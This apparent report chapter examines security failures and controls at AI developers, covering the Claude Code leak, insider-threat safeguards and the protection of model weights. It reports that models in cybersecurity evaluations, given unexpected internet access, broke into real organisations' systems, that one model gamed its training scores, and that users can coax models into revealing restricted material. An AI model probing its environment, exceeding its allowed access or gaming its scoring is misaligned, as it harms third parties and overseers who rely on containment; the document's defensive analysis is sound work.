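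But the phrase describes the cause of the leak, which doesn't change the loss of confidentiality. A competitor who studied the code in April could learn as much from it as if a thief had supplied it. Under European data protection law, the definition of a personal data breach expressly includes accidental disclosure. The Claude Code leak apparently contained no personal data, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

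An accidental leak can leave the owner worse off than a theft. The documents that Linwei Ding took from Google were still trade secrets afterwards, because he hadn't published them. Code that thousands of strangers have read is hard to call a secret. American law gives the owner some protection against a person who knows he has a secret only through someone's mistake, but that protection is difficult to use against thousands of people. Copyright still applies, and the takedown notices relied on it, but it covers the text of the code and not the ideas, which are mostly what a competitor wants.

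Attributing an exposure to "human error" also stops the explanation at the last person who touched the system. In the first exposure, the system published files unless someone remembered to prevent it, and if Ng is right about the build tool, the same was true of the second. Anthropic could fairly say that nobody had broken in, but it still had to explain why one forgotten setting was enough to publish the source code of a major product.

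### Isolated tests with an open connection

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computer systems, so they know which safeguards it needs. In one common exercise, testers build a fictional company on a closed network and ask the model to find information hidden there. The model runs without some of its usual safeguards so that testers can measure what it is able to do, which is acceptable only as long as the network really is closed.

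On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three of its models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during testing, with the first case in April. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines had live internet access without either company knowing, and Anthropic had told the models that they had none. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed.

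Irregular also worked for Anthropic's competitors. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold reports that Meta confirmed in August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let one of Meta's models onto the internet, where it exploited a weakness in another company's systems. The following month, Moon (2026) reported in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* that the same had happened in Google's tests, which dated from May. Irregular says it notified the affected laboratories in late July (Eastern Eye, *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*), about seven weeks before Google's case became public. Irregular's tests were not sealed, unlike the test in the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models escaped by using an unknown software flaw.

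#### What went wrong in the set-up

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company, and Irregular's usual background check did not reveal that the name matched a real but little-known website. Because the internet connection was open, a few models went to the real site and took it for part of the exercise.

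Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, which doesn't fit with Irregular's claim that everything came from one. If one unlucky name was to blame, Irregular mainly needs a better way of choosing names. But the open connection seems the more important fault, because a real company's name does no harm on a closed network. Models from several of Irregular's customers reached the same site, so adding up the victims in each developer's announcement would count some of them twice.

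Irregular's account also describes the conditions its staff worked in. Developers typically want results from thousands of simulations or more within 48 to 72 hours. Some realistic tests need a controlled internet connection, which may help explain why two companies held different beliefs about the same machines. Monitoring was also difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of attack activity, and ordinary security software raises an alarm about nearly everything in them.

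The stray runs were also rare, making up fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, someone who reads 300 random transcripts has about a 3% chance of finding at least one stray run (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰). For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 30,000. But the open connection was presumably there from the start of every run in the affected environments, so a single attempt to load an outside web page could have revealed it before testing began.

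#### How long it took to notice

The January case came to light after about seven months, and those that began in April after three. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the problem. Anthropic has partly conceded the point, writing that better validation, live monitoring or a closer reading of the logs could have revealed the problem sooner. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed an intrusion.

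Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs. After finding that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, it widened the search to about 481 million, of which an automated scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. The wider search found no other cases as serious. Testing the connection in advance would have taken far less work.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models, but by September it held the models' conduct partly responsible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the company had meanwhile told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration. Blaming a misconfiguration in July protected the reputation of Anthropic's models, just as blaming human error in March had protected the reputation of its security. But the company still believes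 that none of the four incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network, and there is little reason to doubt this.

### Designing for people who forget

#### Private by default

In a system that is private by default, a new file stays closed until someone deliberately publishes it. People will forget that step about as often as they forget to mark a file private, but a colleague will soon ask about a missing file, while nobody may notice an exposed one until a stranger finds it. Similarly, if a test machine starts with no outside connection, a test that needs one will fail visibly, and an engineer can then open what is required.

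#### Release checks

An automated release check examines what a company is about to ship. For a program like Claude Code, it could work as follows:

1. The build system produces the package exactly as customers will receive it.
2. A separate program unpacks it and lists every file.
3. The program compares that list with an approved one and searches the files for passwords, debugging material and links to internal storage.
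4. If it finds anything unexpected, it blocks the release.
5. Someone other than the engineer making the release must approve any addition to the list.

The check has to cover the finished package, because a setting can appear correct and still do something its owner didn't expect. Ng recommends that companies have someone independently verify a package's contents before publication, and warns against automating this without human oversight. The warning is fair, since a list of approved files goes out of date and can't reveal that someone has pasted a secret into a permitted file. But a program is more reliable than a person at catching an unexpected debugging file, because it checks every release the same way.

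#### Staged changes and rollback

In a staged change, engineers send a new version or setting to a small share of users, compare the results with those of the old version, and extend it to more users only if nothing looks wrong. They keep the old version ready so they can quickly switch back to it, which is called rollback.

InfoQ (2025) reports that in late August 2025, a wrong server setting corrupted some of Claude's answers for several days. Two other faults overlapped with it, each with different symptoms, so users' complaints didn't point to any single cause. If a service answers 10 million requests a day and a bad setting spoils one answer in a thousand, a full release spoils 10,000 answers on the first day, while a release to 1% of users spoils 100. Releasing to a few users first works only if the company also tests the quality of the answers, because someone still has to recognise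 those 100 as faulty.

Developers can roll back training too. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its scoring system. Engineers restarted from a saved copy that predated the behaviour.

Rollback can restore integrity and availability, but not confidentiality. Anthropic could replace version 2.1.88 with a corrected one, but people had already read what it exposed. Changes that publish something therefore have to be checked before they are released.

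#### Testing that isolation holds

After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices. By default, the test environment's only outside connection should be to the model's interface. Testers should verify this before every evaluation, because the environment may have changed since the last one. They should then have the model look for gaps, under close supervision and with no internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model that can't reach its intended target is more likely to look elsewhere. Irregular adds that testers should recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may have registered a website under one of them.

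Safeguards need regular tests, because a filter that has stopped running raises no alarms and can look the same as one that has had nothing to block. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations. A daily dummy request that the filters should block, sent through the contractors' system, could have revealed the gap within a day instead of eleven months.

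#### Reporting without blame

An employee who expects to lose his job over an error has an incentive to hide it, and the company may first learn of it from a journalist. James Reason argued that people report errors only in what he called a just culture, where they can trust their employer to treat honest errors fairly. In practice, the employee reports the error at once and the employer does not discipline him. Colleagues then write down the sequence of events, ask what made the error easy to make, and assign each fix an owner and a deadline.

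Near misses belong in the same process. RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, recommends reporting them to find latent conditions before they contribute to an accident. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive in two attacks on its own systems, but it published an account of them because it thought others could learn from how such incidents look in practice.

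A saboteur could hide behind such a policy. Wang, the Beijing engineer, said he had thought the files he deleted were useless. The promise therefore covers only honest errors, and investigators need records, such as who changed a setting and when, to check a person's account. The promise shouldn't shield the company either. In its July report, Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and committed to approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to treat staff and a partner, but the organisations whose systems its models entered can still ask who will pay for the damage.

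### What Anthropic changed

In its August post, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and before restarting them it added a program that monitors for signs that a model is probing its surroundings or has unexpectedly got online. If the program detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskier internal tests to stronger isolation and made outside testers' work conditional on the practices described above.

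A review of recent internal tests found further misconfigurations that models had used, so the problem wasn't confined to one contractor. None had led to a break-in outside the test environment. Anthropic said it was still working on these misconfigurations. It was also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections, a remedy aimed at slips and lapses.

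The company made some of the changes before the incidents. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, and required every repaired task to pass a new review before it could return. That spring it also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data, began automatically reviewing changes to its infrastructure code, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

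Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those that outsiders ran. The omission is understandable, because the company was focused on protecting valuable assets and a test full of fictional companies contains nothing worth stealing. The danger came from such a test nonetheless. Anthropic's list of changes is detailed and unusually frank about what failed, but it is the company's own account. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts, and employees will be allowed to share confidential information with it.

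The post doesn't cover the March exposures. After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic said it was introducing measures to prevent a repeat, but did not describe them in its statement. It had a similar leak the year before, so it would be more reassuring to know whether a program now inspects each package before release.

### Workarounds

Every control described here gets in somebody's way at some point, and people trying to finish their work find ways around it. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse showed in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999) that employees wrote passwords down or chose ones that were easy to guess when they had to remember many and change them often. *The Compliance Budget* (2008), by Sasse and two colleagues, argued that staff will put only so much effort into security rules before they stop complying. On this view, a company that keeps adding controls may end up less secure, and it may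 not find out, because employees don't usually report their workarounds.

At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms and the tasks stayed in use. The company doesn't say why. One possible reason is that most flags were false, and a reviewer who has dismissed many false alarms will probably give the next flag little thought.

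Suppose a company makes 1,000 releases a year, of which five contain something secret. A check that catches all five but also wrongly stops 5% of the rest will produce about 50 false alarms, so ten out of eleven alarms will be false. Engineers will soon learn to override them. If the company improves the check until it wrongly stops only 0.5%, there will be about five false alarms a year, and roughly half of all alarms will be real. The improved check catches the same five releases, but engineers are much more likely to take its alarms seriously.

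So the objection holds against badly designed controls but applies less to several of the remedies above. A private default adds no work for a file that should stay private. An accurate release check takes little of an engineer's time unless it finds something. When people have a legitimate need to bypass a control, the company can give them a quick, official way to do it that leaves a record and expires automatically. Anthropic does something like this for tests that need the internet. It allows a connection if the company and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Managers can also learn from overrides, since a check that engineers override every week probably needs repair.

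In response to the dismissed flags, Anthropic is making flags harder to dismiss and is working with the people who build the tasks to make the flags more accurate. Only making flags harder to dismiss would add to the burden that may have caused the problem.

The reply is weaker where a control takes time that people don't have. If Irregular has 48 hours to deliver its results and a thorough test of the isolation takes twelve, the test uses a quarter of the schedule before the work begins. Better design can't eliminate that delay entirely. The developer has to allow a longer deadline or run fewer simulations, and if it does neither, its testers will have a strong reason to skip the check.

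## Limits on what one person can do

Private defaults and release checks help people who forget a step. They do less against an engineer who means harm and knows how the checks work, so companies also limit what anyone can do alone. Most of the methods go back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

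Two of the eight principles matter most against insiders. Least privilege means giving out only the access a task needs, which limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. It also shortens investigations, because investigators have only four programs to examine if only four can write to a file. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock. Different people can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use this principle for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons.

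### One change to a system prompt

In February 2025 an xAI employee could add a sentence to the system prompt of the company's chatbot, Grok, without asking anyone. At a company that applies the 1975 principles, an engineer would have to pass several controls to make the same change.

The first limit is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. For example, an employee's account may let her edit a draft prompt, but only a release program can write to the live prompt, and that program can do nothing else.

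The company also divides its work into compartments, so that people on one project can't see another. She can open the chatbot's prompts and test results, but not the training code or the prompts of other products. In complete isolation, as Saltzer and Schroeder define it, no information or control can flow between compartments. No company could work that way, so some people need access across compartments, and somebody has to decide who gets it.

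Separation of duties means assigning the stages of a task to different people. The engineer writes the sentence, a colleague tests it, and a release team puts it live. Security staff keep the log, which none of the others can alter. The engineer would need help from at least one of these people to make a harmful change and hide it.

Two-person approval is narrower, because it applies to a single action. Before the new prompt goes live, a second authorised person sees the old text, the new text and the engineer's reason for the change, and agrees or refuses. The approval should cover only that exact text, so any further change needs a new approval. The 1975 glossary uses "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, which allows for human judgement and discourages abuse. Even a lenient approver therefore discourages some abuse, because the engineer knows that a colleague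 has seen her request.

Finally, permission to make the release expires after an hour, so the company doesn't have to remember to withdraw it. Wang, the engineer who deleted 89 terabytes in Beijing, got in with a password that nobody had disabled.

A request to copy model weights would follow the same route, but the company should treat it more strictly. In an emergency it may be reasonable to change a prompt before getting approval, but not to copy weights, because nobody can roll back a copy. RAND points out that most uses of the weights don't require flexible read access to all of them, so the company could meet many such requests with an interface that runs the experiment and returns the result.

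### What developers say they use

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. Staff would instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The company says that large technology firms already work this way to reduce insider risk, and that young AI laboratories can afford to do the same.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, including two-party authorisation and stricter change management. The company's *Activating ASL3 Protections* specifies that two-party authorisation covers access to model weights and puts the total number of security controls at more than 100. The controls were aimed mainly at attackers without state backing, and the policy behind them left sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to a passage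 quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*.

OpenAI uses a practice called information tenting, which gives employees access only to projects for which they have specific clearance (The Decoder, *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its*). While the company was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues who were also cleared for it. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that the tents separated code and data as well as conversations. OpenAI also kept some systems offline and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

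These accounts are less independent than their number suggests, because they rely heavily on the same 2025 reporting by the *Financial Times*. OpenAI itself promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models and information systems, but that promise doesn't specify what any of them can do alone. In the Alfozan case, prosecutors say an engineer bugged a conference room he had no authority to enter, so companies that restrict access to documents also need to restrict physical access to rooms.

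### The arithmetic of a second approval

Nobody has a reliable rate for how often AI staff turn malicious, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a given year, independently of everyone else. Each person then has a 99.9% chance of staying honest that year, and the chance that all n people do is 0.999ⁿ.

| Event within one year | Formula | Chance |
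|---|---|---|
| At least one malicious person among 1,000 | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ | 63% |
| At least one among 50 | 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ | 4.9% |
| At least two among 50 | 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹) | 0.12% |
| A lone insider among 50 gets past an approver who waves through 30% of requests unread | 0.3 × 4.9% | 1.5% |

The bracketed term in the third formula is the chance that exactly one person is malicious. The formula subtracts it because collusion takes at least two people.

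Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 reduces the risk by a factor of about thirteen and needs no approver. Requiring a second person's approval reduces it by another factor of forty, provided that person always stops a bad request. If approvers accept 30% of requests without checking them, most of that gain disappears, and a breach by a lone insider with a careless approver becomes twelve times as likely as one by two conspirators. Collusion is the larger danger only if approvers let through fewer than about one bad request in forty. A company with a two-person rule should therefore address careless approvals first.

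The 1.5% figure also depends on the insider trying only once. If a refusal has no consequences and he can try three times, his chance of meeting at least one inattentive approver rises from 30% to about 66% (1 − 0.7³). Someone should investigate refused requests, not just file them.

A colleague who reads a request carefully may still approve a harmful one, because a researcher whose job involves moving model weights will have a good reason to ask for them. The important measure is the share of harmful requests that get approved, for whatever reason. A company can estimate this share by planting test requests that approvers ought to refuse and counting how many they approve.

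A low annual figure can also mislead. The political scientist Scott Sagan warns in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* that events unlikely on any given day become likely over time. At the invented rate, the chance of at least one malicious person among the 50 reaches 39% over ten years (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

### Colleagues are not independent

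The 0.12% figure assumes that each person turns malicious independently of the others, which is the weakest part of the calculation. People who work together have the same managers and often the same complaints. Suppose all the risk falls in one year out of ten, when the company breaks a promise to its staff, and each person then has a 1% chance of turning malicious. Each person's average risk is still 0.1% a year, but the chance of at least two malicious people in the bad year is 8.9%. That averages out at 0.9% a year, more than seven times the original figure.

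Friendship can also make a working pair more likely. The yearly chance of 0.12% is for two people who turn independently. It is too high in one respect, because two strangers who both mean harm may never find out about each other, and asking a colleague to join a theft is dangerous. But a malicious engineer can choose whom to ask, and if he has even a 5% chance of persuading a friend, the yearly chance of a working pair doubles to 0.24%.

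An approver can let a friend's harmful request through without being malicious. Someone willing to scan an absent colleague's badge, as Linwei Ding's former intern did, might also approve a request without asking many questions. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, written by two specialists in nuclear security, warns of a "halo effect", in which managers assume that a well-liked employee is trustworthy. Approvers can make the same mistake. It helps if the system picks the approver, preferably from another team, so that the requester can't choose a friend.

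Administrators are a harder problem, because they may control the approval system itself. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with a user called O'Hara. Even if O'Hara isn't on the list of people with permission to open a file, he may be able to change the list, or change who may change it. Similarly, an administrator who can appoint approvers or switch off the approval rule can, in effect, act alone. xAI already had a review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025, and someone circumvented it.

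The usual answer is to require two people from different departments to approve changes to the approval system too. But someone also administers that rule, so the same problem recurs. The chain has to end somewhere, ideally with a few people who can see everything the others do, or with hardware that will not act without a second approval.

Senior staff can get around a two-person approval rule without touching the system. A vice-president can tell a junior approver that a release can't wait, and the log will then show two approvals for one person's decision. Companies do need exceptions to the rule, because outages happen at night and approvers fall ill. But each exception should expire and leave a record that goes automatically to someone the executive doesn't manage. The rule also has to apply to top executives. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's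 2026 policy as recommending that the whole industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

### Sagan's argument against adding guards

Adding more approvers because one isn't reliable may not make a company more secure. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the best-known warning against this kind of remedy, examines the rush to put more guards on American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan argued that guards, unlike spare parts, affect each other, and gave three reasons why adding them can reduce security.

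One problem with adding guards is the common-mode error, a fault in one component that brings down the whole system. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains it with aircraft engines. A second engine helps if the first stops, but each extra engine could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Likewise, each extra guard might be working for the attackers.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force also makes an insider easier to contain. Five guards facing three attackers are in serious trouble if one guard changes sides, but a force of twenty would be little affected. A very small team may not have enough people for a two-person rule. Bunn conceded that hurried hiring can mean weaker background checks, which would make Sagan's problem worse.

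Requiring a second person's approval makes theft from an AI company harder, but allowing more people to give that approval makes it easier, because a thief needs only one accomplice among them. At a hypothetical rate of one malicious person per 1,000, the chance that a list of approvers includes at least one is 0.5% for a list of five and 4.8% for a list of 49.

Sagan's next premise is social shirking, which means that people take less care when they know that others are also responsible. Don Norman, who writes about design, argues similarly in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that the more people check something, the less thoroughly each of them checks it.

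Few people would deny that guards shirk when others share the work, but whether this matters depends on how much they shirk. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. The force is most effective with two guards, at about 84%, and useless with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never collapses. With a reduction of only 5%, it approaches 100%. No public data showed which curve was right, so Sagan's numbers show only that shirking could defeat the purpose of adding guards.

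If one approver stops 70% of harmful requests, two independent approvers who each maintain that rate will stop 91% (1 − 0.3²). Shirking cancels the benefit only if each approver's rate falls to about 45%, since 1 − 0.55² is about 70%. That is a large drop, but it could happen to people who sign dozens of requests a day. Bunn wanted to measure such effects in mock attacks on nuclear sites, which are expensive and rare. An AI company handles requests constantly, so it could measure the effect of shirking in a few weeks by planting harmful test requests.

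Sagan's last premise is overcompensation, the idea that people who feel safer take bigger risks. Ghaffarzadegan tested the premises in a computer simulation. In the simulation, infiltration by insiders made adding guards backfire, and shirking made the problem worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a failure by itself, but it left the system more exposed to an insider. A simulation like this can only show what follows from its assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan also reports Yellman's objection that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

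I think overcompensation deserves more attention in AI companies than the simulation suggests. Managers who trust the approval system may see little harm in giving more people access, since every request needs a second person's consent. In the worked example, suppose they raise the number of people with access from 50 to 200 while approvers still approve 30% of requests without properly checking them. The yearly chance that a lone insider succeeds is then 5.8% (1 − 0.9997²⁰⁰), higher than the 4.9% with 50 people and no approval system.

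Sagan's argument therefore shows that a company can't measure its security by multiplying its approvers' failure rates. It doesn't show that a second approver is a bad idea, and Bunn notes that Sagan never recommended against more guards.

### Splitting a key between several people

An approval system is a program that checks a rule, so someone who controls the program can change the rule. Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* describes a method that doesn't have this weakness. It splits a secret, such as the key to encrypted model weights, among several people so that a chosen number of them (the threshold) can recover it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

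Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, with a slope chosen at random, say 5. The line is y = 7 + 5x. Each person gets one point on it:

- Ana gets y = 12, at x = 1
- Ben gets y = 17, at x = 2
- Chloe gets y = 22, at x = 3

Two points determine a line. If Ana and Chloe combine their points, they can find the slope, (22 − 12) / 2 = 5, and step back from x = 1 to x = 0 to get the secret, 12 − 5 = 7. Ana alone can draw a line of any slope through her point, so she can't tell where the right one crosses the axis.

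In ordinary arithmetic, Ana could still learn something about the secret. If she knew that the slope was a positive whole number, for example, she would know that the secret was below 12. Shamir avoided this by using arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as a clock wraps around at 12. With the prime 11, the three shares become the remainders 1, 6 and 0. Ana now holds 1, and she learns nothing from it because every possible secret from 0 to 10 fits her share with exactly one slope. Real systems use enormous primes. To require three people instead of two, they can replace the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

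With five shares and a threshold of three, two colleagues can lose their shares without locking the company out, and two thieves still can't open anything. No administrator can lower the threshold by changing a setting. The method also reduces the number of pairs who could conspire, since 50 people form 1,225 pairs and three share-holders form only three. If each person has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, the invented rate used here, the chance that two of the three are malicious is about 0.0003%, roughly 400 times lower than for the 50.

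Splitting a key among several people protects it only until they combine their shares, because the whole key then exists on one computer and whoever controls that computer can copy it. The person who created the key may also have seen all of it. A model that answers customers around the clock needs its weights decrypted the whole time, so splitting a key works better for backups and rarely used master keys than for daily work. Later methods let the holders sign or decrypt jointly without ever assembling the key. This removes the risk of someone copying the assembled key, but the decrypted weights still need protection.

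### AI tools that search across compartments

Compartments were designed for people who open files one at a time. An internal AI assistant that has indexed the whole company can read across every compartment and summarise the result in seconds, whether or not the person asking has a right to see it. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem before AI assistants existed, using the word "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data.

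The obvious remedy is to give the assistant only the permissions of the person asking. When an engineer types a question, the system checks that she has access to each document before the assistant can read it. This check has to happen at the search stage, because users can get a model to reveal restricted material it has read, even if it was instructed not to. The check can't protect internal documents that the company used to train the assistant, because their contents are already in the model's weights, without labels showing who may see them.

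Even with correct permissions, employees can piece together a secret from documents they are allowed to read. An engineer may be entitled to open a hardware order, a meeting calendar and a list of failed tests, none of them secret, which together might reveal the size and launch date of an unannounced model. Before internal AI search tools, she would have had to find the documents and notice the connection herself, and that effort gave the company some unplanned protection. The questions that Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal tool looked just as innocent. A company can keep its most sensitive projects out of the tool's index, but it can't write permissions that cover every combination of harmless facts.

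The assistants are also gaining the kind of access that staff have. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026) point out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls, private code and even model weights. They propose that developers tell regulators how many people have each level of access, in a confidential annex so that the figures don't help an attacker.

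Two-person approval needs rethinking for the same reason. If an engineer directs one AI agent to write a change and another to approve it, only one person has agreed. Having a different engineer's agent review the change is better, but if both agents run on the same model, they may well overlook the same fault, which is an example of Sagan's common-mode error. An AI reviewer can help by reading every request, including the 30% that a tired human would approve without proper checking, as long as a human who didn't make the request must still approve the dangerous ones.

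### What secrecy costs

Compartments slow research down. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting, OpenAI's practice of compartmentalizing work, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* repeats the remark and adds that OpenAI has since refined the policy.

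Researchers mind being split into sealed teams because it limits who they can compare notes with. Sixty people in one open group can form 1,770 pairs, while three sealed teams of twenty can form only 570. The split reduces what one leaker can reveal to a third, but it also removes two thirds of the possible conversations, including those in which someone would learn that another team had already tried an idea and failed. Sealing teams makes more sense for a method that rivals don't have than for routine engineering that they have probably worked out themselves.

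Secrecy may also weaken criticism inside the company. A safety researcher who isn't cleared for a project can't object to it, and the people who are cleared have usually chosen to work on it and want it to succeed. If they find a dangerous result, they may have few colleagues they can lawfully ask whether they are overreacting. Managers can also restrict access to keep out an inconvenient critic, which looks the same to outsiders as good security.

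Giving safety reviewers access to every compartment would make them the most useful people in the company for a spy to recruit. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. The figure illustrates that people hired to protect something usually have extensive access to it. It doesn't prove that guards are less honest than other staff, because it leaves out how many of the staff were guards.

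A better arrangement is to separate the information reviewers need from the information competitors want. To judge whether a model is dangerous, a reviewer needs its test results, the conditions of the tests and the ability to run more of them, but usually not the training method that made the model cheap to build. A company could therefore restrict each method to a small group while sharing safety findings much more widely. People who receive the findings would have a right to ask for more detail, and a named person would have to answer. This won't always work, because sometimes the method itself creates the danger, as when Anthropic accidentally trained models on their own written-out reasoning. Then some reviewers have to see the method too, under the same two-person and time-limited rules as everyone else.

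## Keeping model weights inside

Two-person approval depends on how carefully the second person checks each request. Other barriers act on the data itself, making it hard for even someone with permission to use a model's weights to take them out. These barriers suit weights better than almost anything else an AI company owns, because weights are very large and most people who use them never need to read them.

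A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Someone who memorised a thousand parameters a day would need about 2.7 million years to learn them all. RAND contrasts weights with a model's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections, which an engineer can memorise and take elsewhere, and which many more people have to know. A company can keep the weights where approved software uses them and nobody copies them, but it can't confine know-how this way.

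### Copies, encryption and keys

A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy of the weights. If each copy has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaks is 3% with three copies and 33% with forty (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). At SL2, researchers may copy weights from server to server. At SL3, the company keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and each new full copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive. This stops a researcher from duplicating a model for convenience and then forgetting it. The control works only if the company's list of copies is complete and the people who can add to it are honest.

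Encryption scrambles the weights so that they are useless without a key. RAND recommends it both at rest (for stored files) and in transit (for data crossing a network), with 256-bit keys for stored weights from SL2 upwards. There are about 10⁷⁷ such keys, far too many to try. A technician who steals a disk or a network engineer who records the traffic therefore gets nothing useful. But encryption doesn't hinder an engineer whose account can decrypt the weights. It also means that the secret to guard is a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights.

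A company can keep those 32 bytes in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request but never releases it. An administrator can have the module decrypt something while he works there, but he can't take the key with him when he leaves. The company still has to trust the module's manufacturer and whoever decides which requests the module accepts. At SL5, RAND also rules out any backup method for recovering a lost key. That removes a back door, but it also means a saboteur who destroys the key makes whatever it encrypts permanently unreadable.

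### Confidential computing

Encryption at rest and in transit leaves a gap. To run a model, the processor needs the weights unscrambled, and anyone who controls the computer may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by processing the weights inside a protected part of the chip:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which serves as the chip's identity.
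2. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with that key.
3. The developer's own server checks both, and sends the encrypted weights only if they match what it expects.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer can't read.
5. The chip runs an approved program, which lets out only the model's answer.

This stops a system administrator from reading the weights, even one who works for a cloud company. Anthropic's policy lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers it must withstand, and *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that it probably could not withstand such teams at the cloud companies that host its weights. Confidential computing would let the host's staff keep the machines running without being able to read what is in them. The developer would still have to trust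 the chip's manufacturer and the people who approve the program in step 5, because an approved program that outputs the weights would bypass the protection.

The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, although RAND judged the technology not ready for production in mid-2024. One remaining gap is that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for RAND's highest security level. Chip vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, so a technician with tools and time in the server room may still get through. Current products don't prevent someone from combining individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data, either.

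### Restricted interfaces and isolated networks

A restricted interface lets people use the weights only through a small set of functions that security staff have checked. Customers already work this way through the API. RAND suggests a similar interface for researchers who want to adjust a model, with one function to run the model on an input and another to pass corrections back through it. The researcher would never read the weights, which stops an authorised researcher from quietly copying them. This protection depends on the staff who certify each function. Their job is hard because a function that reveals almost nothing about the weights in one call may reveal a great deal over a billion calls.

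For research that needs the weights themselves, RAND recommends an isolated, or air-gapped, network. Its computers have no outside connection and are kept in a room where nobody may bring a phone or a storage device. Engineers can run whatever they like on this network. This setup stops an intruder who has stolen an engineer's password, as well as an engineer with a USB stick if the guards find it. RAND warns that searches may become less reliable as electronics get easier to conceal.

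### The arithmetic of an export limit

An export limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Unlike an alarm, it works even if nobody recognises the theft. If all outgoing data passes through it, the limit can stop any insider who tries to send the weights out over the network, even one with full permission to use them.

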